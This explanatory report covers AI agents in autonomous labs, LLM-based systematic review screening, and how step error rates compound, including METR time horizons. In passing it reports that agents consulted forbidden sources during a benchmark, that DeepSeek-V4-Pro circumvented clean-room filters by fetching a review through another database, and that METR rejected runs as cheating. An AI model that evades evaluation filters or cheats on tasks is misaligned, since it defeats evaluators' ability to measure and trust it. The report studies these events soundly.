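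### The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials

The original paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the diffraction patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab group had classed as full successes:

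- In 18 samples, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one so badly that it was no evidence for the structure.
- In eight, the structure used for the fit was not the one originally predicted.
- In 24, nothing showed that the sample was the predicted compound rather than a known, less orderly version of it.
- In three, the identification was right but other chemists had already reported the compound.

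The most common error comes from how the databases describe crystals. Their calculations give every atom a definite place, so in a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, each metal has its own positions. In a real sample, the two metals may share the same positions at random, and the result is often a material that chemists already know. For the A-Lab target Mg₃NiO₄, the predicted ordering would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. The crystal's repeating unit is 4.203 ångströms wide, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide (4.214) to nickel oxide (4.172). A random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom should have almost exactly this width, and chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

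Five more of the reported compounds contained lead and antimony. Leeman and colleagues judged them to be disordered compounds known since the 1980s and related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used in several variants.

More broadly, they objected to looking only for confirmation. A chemist who claims a new material should also check whether known materials could explain the same pattern. The earlier calculation about faulty checkers assumed that false acceptances happen at random. This error could instead recur for any target with a known disordered version, so running more experiments would produce more false discoveries.

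*Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the claims. The team reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the new analysis. It upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

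These changes account for the different totals in circulation:

| Stage of the count | Targets | Made by the A-Lab | Inconclusive | Not made | Made, including two finished by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 58 | 41 | 0 | 17 | 43 |
| Without the compound from the training data | 57 | 40 | 0 | 17 | 42 |
| With the four doubtful compounds set aside | 57 | 36 | 4 | 17 | 38 |

The last column adds two targets that people obtained by regrinding the A-Lab's failed samples and baking them at higher temperatures. Leeman and colleagues also use the number 36 in their critique, but for a different set. They followed the A-Lab group's own classification, which divided the 43 compounds into 36 full successes, including the two finished by hand, and seven partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the sample.

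Some disagreements remain after the correction because the two groups define success differently. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. They argue that the databases list only ordered structures because the calculations can't represent a position shared between two elements. They consider a prediction useful if it leads a laboratory to a compound that can be made, even if its atoms are less ordered than predicted. This standard is reasonable for testing recipes, but it gives much weaker support to a claim of discovery, since the disordered version may have been in the literature for decades.

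The surviving result is that, for 36 of 57 targets (63%), the A-Lab found a recipe that yielded the target in its ordered or partly disordered form, often alongside other products. The recipe models had not seen those targets in training. This claim is smaller than the original one, and people had to confirm it by hand, more than two years later, because the laboratory had not done so itself.

Human chemists can make similar mistakes about novelty. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Most did not form as predicted, and ten formed disordered structures related to the predicted ones. Four formed ordered structures that nobody had reported. The group had screened out known compounds beforehand, mainly using the databases,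 but a later literature search, done before publication, showed that three of its products were already known. The A-Lab's low yield of new materials therefore reflects the quality of the predictions as well as the laboratory's own analysis.

### An agent that chooses measurements

The A-Lab's first campaign relied on specialised models. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of a general language model, Claude Opus 5, in a chemistry laboratory at the University of Toronto. The aim was to find which oxidant, and how much of it, best converts a simple starting material into an orange-type dye compound.

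The agent proposed a set of conditions using the oxidants in stock, and chemists reviewed them. People then prepared a 28-well plate with six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls.

From there the agent decided which well to measure next and interpreted the results. It worked within limits that it had drafted from a researcher's requirements and that the researcher had approved. The limits covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument settings, the volume and number of injections (each injection is one measurement of one sample), and the wells the agent could use. The agent could not command the instrument directly. Software checked each request against the limits and the state of the equipment, and it refused or deferred 12 requests while the agent made 465 tool calls. Most of the 12 were clashes or repetitions, such as submitting a well that was already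 in the queue. Once, the agent tried to start an injection before the researcher had enabled it to act. The software refused, and the request was posted for the researcher to review.

The researcher in charge got around the limits more easily. About 20 minutes after approving them, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface did not allow changes to an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the database and skipped the approval step.

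Potassium permanganate at the highest strength produced the most dye. The best wells of the next three oxidant systems reached about 7% to 8% of its level. Some of those systems used up nearly all the starting material but made little dye, so an agent that looked only at how much had reacted would have chosen badly. The agent also flagged two wells where the sample transfer had probably failed. It noticed signs of an impurity in the weakest samples and reported the amount of dye in them as an upper bound.

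Because the agent had measured every well, this run did not test its ability to choose which wells to measure. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the experiment with a simulated instrument, which returned the stored measurement for a well only when the agent selected it. They ran 23 campaigns with different limits on the number of injections. With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best condition. With four it did so in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it always did. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 if the 28 wells were measured in random order.

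Random order is an easy standard to beat. The winning well held the strongest dose of its oxidant, so a fixed rule to test each oxidant at its strongest dose first would have reached it within six injections. That rule benefits from hindsight, but a chemist might well try it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the agent with fixed schedules or standard optimisation software. The replay shows that the agent used its results and chemical knowledge sensibly, but it does not show that the screen needed a language model.

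The agent thus closed the epistemic loop on one plate. The operational loop covered only measurement, because people had made the samples. The two failed wells never gave usable data. People also did much to close the evidential loop. Three organic chemists reviewed the agent's identification of the product, and the group made a reference sample of the dye, which gave the same signals as the product. Each condition had only one well, so repeating the reactions might change the ranking, although permanganate's lead was large.

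### Google's false hits

Google has tested whether agents can recover from misleading instrument readings. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (2026) presents this work as a way for agents to learn from repeated cycles of design and physical measurement. In one project, described in *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a protein. People chose two main target proteins, myoglobin and thrombin, and set a budget of about 1,000 candidates per round for three rounds.

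The laboratory attached the protein to magnetic beads, mixed in the candidates, pulled the beads out and sequenced the DNA that came with them. DNA can also stick to the beads themselves, or to proteins in general, and a candidate that does so looks like a success unless the experiment includes controls, such as bare beads and other proteins.

In the first round, 10.2% of the new myoglobin designs counted as hits. Many were G-quadruplexes, which are compact four-stranded DNA structures, and the agents continued to include many of them in the second round. More of the second-round pool stuck to the myoglobin beads, but the controls showed that most of the binders were not specific to myoglobin. Of 89 binders in the comparison, 72 also bound to something else, so only 19.1% were specific, down from 75.0% in the first round. After correction for binding to bare beads, the hit rate fell to 3.7%.

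Without human help, an agent traced the lack of specificity to G-quadruplexes, which made up 97% of the nonspecific binders. For the third round, the agents moved most of the designs to other folds. The hit rate rose to 33.5%, and 72.4% of binders were specific. On thrombin, the hit rate rose from zero to 26.0% and then 42.1%, after the agents worked out that the fixed ends of the DNA strands had been interfering with the binding region.

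This is the clearest case of epistemic closure among these laboratories, and it supports transfer. The agents had to find out why a measurement was misleading and change their strategy, which is more than picking the next item from a list. But they could find this out only because the experiment included the right controls. When Cutts and colleagues trained a simpler model on early results without subtracting the bare-bead background, it learned to favour the sticky folds and predicted later rounds worse than chance.

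The group partly checked the screening results by making eight of the thrombin candidates individually and testing them outside the pooled screen, although still on beads. Six showed more binding as the concentration rose. The four strongest were the agents' modifications of published aptamers, while the four entirely new designs bound weakly or hardly at all. The tests did not include close relatives of the targets, such as haemoglobin for myoglobin, so any claim of specificity applies only to the small set of alternatives tested.

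Agents have also improved a measurable outcome on a larger scale. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent, connected to the robots of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, ran more than 36,000 reactions and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. Cost is a convenient target because success requires only a lower figure, whereas a new material must also differ from every known one.

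### How much human repair remains

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller et al., 2026) describes VERID, Google's system for catching robot failures that never appear in the results table. VERID keeps a digital model of the workbench, including the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips, and simulates every set of commands before the robot carries it out. In one test, an agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together. The simulator rejected the move because the tips span 72.0 millimetres and the trough is 71.2 millimetres long, and the agent switched to seven tips.

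The simulator can't catch physical effects it doesn't model. In another test, an agent had to dilute dyes twofold at each step, but most were getting only 1.4 to 1.5 times weaker. The agent noticed the discrepancy and suspected poor mixing. A human operator found the specific cause by watching the video. The pipette tips were working at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected and the floor partly blocked the openings. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing over a greater height brought the dilution to between 1.92 and 1.99 times per step.

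An agent diagnosed a later fault on its own. One of eight pipette channels seemed to deliver too little dye, and it was the only channel that had stayed dry during the earlier mixing with seven tips. The agent left a different channel dry, and the apparent fault moved to that channel. The dry channel had delivered the right amount, and the other seven had delivered too much because dye clung to the inside of their tips. These tests used only coloured water, which is much simpler than most biological samples, but the agent reasoned as a good technician would.

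Google describes its laboratory system as a research prototype in which scientists still review the DNA sequences, check the protocols and watch over the robots, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026).

The Berkeley group has since built a second A-Lab for air-sensitive materials. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to make 352 samples in a search for better battery materials, with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 proposing experiments. Of the first 75 samples the agents proposed, one (1.33%) met both of the group's criteria, and of the last 75, four (5.33%) did. This is weak evidence of learning, because at least four of those five successes would fall in the last 75 about 18% of the time even if the agents had not improved.

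People seal each of those samples under a film by hand before the X-ray measurement. Fei and colleagues consider full automation technically feasible, but they kept some handling manual for reasons of cost, robustness and flexibility. Manual work kept for these reasons is weak evidence of what AI can or can't do.

Repairs are harder to plan for. According to Scientific American, the original A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but a jammed rack, a spilled sample or running out of ingredients can stop it. The robots can't always reset themselves, so the lab alerts a graduate student, who may log in from bed, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

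## Filtering and summarising scientific literature

Filtering and summarising published research also mixes closed and open tasks. A systematic review tries to gather every study that bears on a question and work out what the studies show together. In medicine, the best-known collection is the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which informs clinical decisions and health policy. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that one review often takes more than 1,000 person-hours. A review has six stages.

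1. Question. Reviewers specify the patients, the treatment, the alternative to compare it with and the outcomes that matter.
2. Search. They write a search string, such as "(hip OR knee) AND replacement AND antibiotic", and run it in several databases.
3. Screening. They check each title and abstract against written criteria, then check the full text of the studies that remain.
4. Data extraction. They copy the numbers they need from each study into a table, such as how many patients recovered in each group.
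5. Judgement of bias. They assess whether a study's design could have distorted its result, for example because patients knew which treatment they were getting.
6. Synthesis. They combine the results, often as an average that gives more weight to more precise studies, and write a conclusion that includes how certain the evidence is.

Abstract screening has nearly all the properties of a closed task. Reviewers set the criteria before the work starts, the system can only keep or reject each abstract, and rereading one takes almost no time or computing power. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* adds that the texts are short and that a model can judge each one separately, whereas people's standards may drift as they work through thousands. Checking the system's decisions is less reliable, because testers usually compare them with those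 of the original reviewers, who also make mistakes.

The search is much more open because reviewers can always try another synonym or database, and they have no clear sign that they have found everything. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, describes this as the problem of telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". Synthesis is also open, because careful reviewers can read the same trials and disagree about how much confidence the trials deserve.

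### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant records that a screening system keeps. Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that it rejects, and precision is the share of kept records that are relevant. If a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 are relevant, a system with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would keep 95 relevant abstracts and 495 irrelevant ones, a precision of about 16%.

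| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Irrelevant | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Precision is only 95/590, or about 16%, but the reviewers now have 590 records to examine instead of 10,000. The 495 irrelevant records take some time to reject, while the five lost studies could change the review's conclusion. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* therefore prioritises sensitivity. Overall accuracy would be a bad guide because a system that rejected every abstract would be right 99% of the time.

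Now suppose that 125 relevant studies exist and the search string found only 100 of them. If the review keeps 95 of those, its true recall is 76%. Perfect screening would raise this only to 80%. Screening scores don't account for the other 25 studies, because testers calculate the scores only from records that the search found.

### How well language models screen

The strongest results come from otto-SR, a system introduced in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025). A user uploads search results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 screens them, and a second OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, extracts the data. Otto-SR screened 32,357 records from five reviews with 96.7% sensitivity and 97.9% specificity, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate on 4,495 data points from seven reviews, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

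At otto-SR's rates, the search in the example would leave about 97 relevant and 208 irrelevant records, doubling the precision to 32%. But the share of all 125 relevant studies left after filtering would rise only from 76% to 77%.

The developers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which meant screening 146,276 records. According to the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. Two people reviewed every discrepancy before the final analysis, in which two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and another lost one. The developers estimate that the work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, but otto-SR did not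 have to devise the questions or the searches.

No independent replication of otto-SR seems to have appeared, and tests of other systems give more mixed results. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* compared three models on five reviews. Depending on the review, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 kept 90% to 100% of the relevant studies at the abstract stage, and Qwen 2.5 kept 77% to 89%. Some of this variation is chance. One review had only 20 eligible studies, so each missed study lowered recall by five percentage points.

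Screening performance also depends on the prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on older open models and found an average sensitivity of 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

Screening also gets harder at the full-text stage. *Accelerating the pace and accuracy of systematic reviews using AI* tested a GPT-4 program on four reviews. Its specificity was 83.6% on abstracts but 47.4% on full texts, while its sensitivity stayed above 97%. Abstract screening has already removed the obviously irrelevant studies, so those left to reject are probably the difficult cases.

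*Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* points out that most published tests used models that are now outdated. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The high scores show that models from 2024 and 2025 could already screen abstracts well, at least on some reviews.

### Finding all the studies

A language model can write a search string, but the quality varies a great deal. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) measured how many of the studies in 81 published reviews a model's searches found. Average recall was 62%, but 35 of the strings found every study and 18 found none. A better prompt raised the average to 87%, with 62 strings finding every study and three finding none. The test excluded reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records, but many real searches are larger.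 The median is 2,928 records in the field data that *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) cites.

Even a perfect score in that test means only that the model's search matched the human one, and people also miss studies. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports a cardiology test in which ChatGPT-5 found only 25 of the 59 articles that human reviews had included. The model also found 34 articles that the reviews had not included, and raters judged 12 of these relevant.

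Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake, gives a rough estimate of how many relevant articles both the human reviews and ChatGPT-5 missed. Of the articles that raters judged relevant, 24 turned up in both searches, 18 only in the human reviews and 12 only in ChatGPT-5's results. ChatGPT-5 therefore found 24 of the 42 relevant articles in the human reviews, or 57%. If it found the same share of all relevant articles, its 36 imply a total of about 63. The two searches found 54 between them, so both missed about nine. The number missed is probably higher, because both searches are likely to find the same well-known articles.

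Agents that search the web on their own have done worse. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven agents found 21% of the papers experts had cited on a topic. Three newer agents reached at most 25%, mainly by listing more papers. But experts choose what to cite partly by taste, so 100% is not a realistic target.

Cheap screening could make part of the search a closed task too. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) proposed having a model read the records in a medical database instead of filtering them with a search string, and compared the two methods for finding randomised trials in one month of records. If reading a whole database this way becomes affordable, reviewers won't need to guess the right keywords, although they would still miss studies that aren't in the database.

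Agents have also had trouble collecting a complete set of files from a single website. In *From Simple to Impossible*, a study for the Technology Policy Institute, Lovin and Wallsten (2025) had agents use a web browser to get data on fibre broadband in Iowa from a US government site. They tested OpenAI's computer-use preview model, Google's Gemini 2.5 equivalent and four versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.7, 4 and 4.5), with 25 runs per task.

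| Task | Average complete success |
|---|---|
| Download the latest file, with exact instructions | 52% |
| Download the latest file, with vaguer instructions | 46% |
| Download "all the fiber data" | 0% |
| Download three years of data and calculate yearly gains (without Claude 3.5) | 0% |

The 52% understates how often the agents got the file, because the scoring did not count a run as a complete success if the agent downloaded the file twice or went on to open it. Including those runs raises the average to about 81%.

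The 0% for "all the fiber data" should be read with the site's layout in mind, because the site shows the latest release by default and keeps earlier ones behind a menu, which only Gemini opened. Most agents took the latest release and stopped, and Lovin and Wallsten accept that the prompt could have been clearer. When the final task named the period from December 2022 to December 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fetched all three years in every run, though it kept downloading them again. It could use the menu, but it did not look for earlier releases when the prompt didn't mention them. This resembles the earlier problem of noticing that a decision table lacks a column.

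The study's zeros are a poor estimate of what current agents can do, because all six models are now more than a year old and the study found fast progress between models. On the simplest task, Claude 3.5 failed outright in 76% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about a year later, failed outright in 4%. An agent has since published an iPhone app, which involved a much longer series of online steps. The agents in the study also had at most 50 steps per run, and none tried to write a script for the calculation, as a programmer probably would.

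### From studies to conclusions

Taherinezhad and colleagues built AutoSynthesis, a system that carries out a whole review from a plain-language question. They tested it on whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages, usually human-written ones, and compared the result with a published review by experts. AutoSynthesis retrieved only 28 records and used eight studies, including five of the seven in the experts' review. Its search missed one of the other two, and it could not download the second. One of the three studies it added was about which messages people preferred rather than which persuaded them.

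AutoSynthesis estimated an effect of 0.143 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.059 to 0.226), while the experts estimated 0.020. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the results similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance from earlier work on reanalyses. But under that tolerance, any estimate from −0.18 to 0.22 would count as similar, including negative ones, which would mean that human messages persuade better. A reader of the automated review would conclude that language models have a small advantage, although the experts' estimate shows almost none.

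Taherinezhad and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the search. Extraction may also have contributed, since the seven effect sizes they could match between the reviews correlated at only 0.69.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger test, which covers the step from question to conclusion. Its benchmark, SciConBench, is built from Cochrane reviews and had 9,107 questions in January 2026 and 9,214 by October. An agent searches the web and writes a one-paragraph answer to each question. A language model then splits the answer and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts and compares them.

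Precision in this test is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the facts in the reviewers' conclusion that the agent covers. The factual F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so an answer with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.3 scores 0.4.

The reviews are online, and agents looked them up even when told not to, so Jung and colleagues also ran the test under "clean-room" conditions, with filters that blocked the target review and anything published after it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filters by recalling a review's identification number and fetching the text through another database, until the group closed that route.

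On 268 recent reviews, the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.508 without the filters and 0.337 with them. In a later clean-room test on 185 reviews, most of them newer, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, and six other recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The two sets of reviews differ, so the improvement is approximate.

Under clean-room conditions, the review supported 45% of o3-deep-research's facts, contradicted 6%, and did neither for the other 49%, some of which may be true. These scores therefore do not mean that most of what the agents wrote was false. Still, the average answer had about 30 facts, so 6% is roughly two contradictions per answer, and 73% of answers had at least one. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers, but nobody has measured what a second team of experts would score.

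Surprisingly, searching did not help GPT-5.1, which scored 0.332 from memory alone and 0.300 with clean-room search. Its training data may have included earlier editions of the same reviews, which Cochrane updates periodically.

Jung and colleagues also read 20 of the agents' logs. They found synthesis errors in 18, such as overstating very uncertain evidence or inventing an effect size, and errors in finding or choosing sources in six. The count of six may be too low, because a misread study is easier to spot in a log than a study the agent never found.

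The clean-room test is stricter than ordinary use, where an agent should read an existing Cochrane review. OpenEvidence, an AI service for clinicians, could read the reviews and scored 0.522, but 51% of its answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

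## How success on single steps combines into success on a whole job

A systematic review has six stages, and a serious mistake at any of them can spoil the conclusion. Suppose an agent gets each stage right 90% of the time, and a mistake at one stage doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. It then gets all six right with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%. In general, if all n steps of a job must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the job succeeds with probability p^n.

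Small error rates therefore matter a great deal in long jobs. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. It completes a 500-step job less than 1% of the time.

Under the formula, any error makes the whole job fail, but people and agents notice and fix many of their mistakes. If the agent fixes 90% of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises to 0.999, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time. But when the agent rechecks its work, it may also spoil steps that were fine. If it wrongly "corrects" 0.5% of its good steps, the job's success rate falls to about 55%.

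### When steps depend on one another

If each of a job's 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time and nobody knows how the errors are related, the job's success rate could be anything from 0% to 99%. It is 0% if no two errors fall in the same job, because jobs average one error each, so every job then has exactly one. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of jobs.

When errors share a cause, the success rate on whole jobs moves towards the higher figure. An agent that misreads a client's request may get dozens of steps wrong in that one job, so at the same average error rate, more of the other jobs have no errors.

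Shared causes of error also make redundancy less effective. Suppose three agents do every step and the majority decides. If each agent errs on 1% of steps and their errors are independent, the majority errs on 0.03% of steps, and a 100-step job succeeds 97% of the time. But three copies of one model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If a tenth of each agent's errors are shared by all three, the job's success rate falls to about 88%.

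Errors can also lead to further errors. This matters in jobs that can survive a few mistakes, but not in jobs where every step must be right, because the first error has already ruined those. It also matters when a poor choice makes later steps harder without being an error itself. If a programmer stores data in an awkward format, the code may pass every test for a week and then make each new feature harder to add.

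A step may even become harder because it belongs to a longer job. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* with chains of simple arithmetic. The model starts with a digit, multiplies it by the first number in one list, adds the first number in another, and repeats this with the result and the next pair of numbers. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when they were the first half of the longer one.

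If the model got each half of the 48-step chain right 87% of the time, about 76% of runs would get all 48 steps right (0.87 × 0.87). Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% did. The later sums were no harder in themselves. In another experiment, Zhao gave the model the correct 24th value and set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, and the error rate fell to roughly that of a fresh 24-step chain.

Most of the extra errors in the first 24 steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger effect on longer chains, about half of which came from the lists. Both models are far weaker than today's best agents and did arithmetic without tools, so the effect may differ in size for those agents. Still, the experiment shows that a success rate from a short task can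 be wrong for the same steps in a longer one. It also suggests splitting a long job at points where somebody can verify the intermediate result.

### Time horizons and half-lives

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into countable steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates this figure.

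1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, with the same instructions as the agents, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
2. It runs the agent about six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve to the results, with the probability of success falling as the logarithm of human time rises.
4. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

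A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. It doesn't cover every kind of two-hour task, because METR's suite consists mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, most of them closed and less messy than ordinary work.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, connected these horizons with the arithmetic of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

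success = 2^(−t/h).

This is p^n with very short steps. The horizon works like a half-life, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work can't complete a two-day task just as reliably by working a second day, because it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days.

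The formula also gives the horizon for higher success rates. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.322h, so an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds.

Ord found that the half-life curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes on the half-life curve. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. The half-life curve fitted human results less well. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

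In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve,

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k),

in which k = 1 gives the half-life model and a smaller k means that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. The best value of k was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon, as the following figures for a one-hour horizon show.

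| Model of failure | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (k = 1) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
| Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |

More recent results also suggest that the half-life model is too optimistic about short tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for the 50% horizon and 1.5 hours for the 80% horizon. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, and a k of 0.6 predicts 1.8 hours. The margins are wide, however, and the 50% horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours.

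Nobody knows the agents' 99% horizon, the length of task they can do with the 99% reliability that much useful work requires. Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the curve with k, but that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

### What the curve can't show

METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks and doesn't follow an agent's progress through any one of them. A falling failure rate therefore doesn't show that an agent which gets through the first hour of a task without failing has understood it and is now less likely to fail.

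Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, yet its average success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The curve flattens because the agent almost always fails hard tasks that take an hour or more, so nearly all its successes at those lengths are on easy ones.

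Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life paper. Zhao proved a stronger result, that no curve of either usual shape can rule out a failure rate that rises during a task, however precisely METR measures the curve. Repeated runs of the same task give more information, and Zhao's reanalysis of them suggests a rising rate for several leading models. But that interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the corresponding assumption failed in Zhao's own experiment with the sums.

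Human time also doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but rises steadily beyond that. Extending the length of task an AI can complete from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The results also don't fit a constant risk of failure per minute, which would make a 30-minute task clearly harder than a three-minute one.

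### METR's 2026 figures

During 2026, the best agents started to become too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only weeks earlier, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

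METR published its latest results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had calculated a doubling time of 196.5 days, about six and a half months, for the longer period covered by its previous task suite.

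The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cheating adds more uncertainty. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

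Even if the one-week figure were firm, agents would succeed on only about half of tasks that long. If a working week is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is still an eighth of the 50% horizon, agents would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about five hours. That would still be a large advance on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.

### Succeeding every time

A 50% success rate can mean that the agent completes half the tasks every time, or that it completes every task half the time. Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, distinguishes the two.

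Suppose an agent processes 90% of a company's orders correctly on average. If it has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every order, the probability that it gets the same order right eight times out of eight (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always succeeds on 90% of the orders and always fails on the other 10%, the average pass^8 is 90%. The company can then find out which orders the agent fails on and keep those away from it. If the failures are spread evenly, any order can fail, but a second attempt will usually succeed, provided that somebody notices the first one failed.

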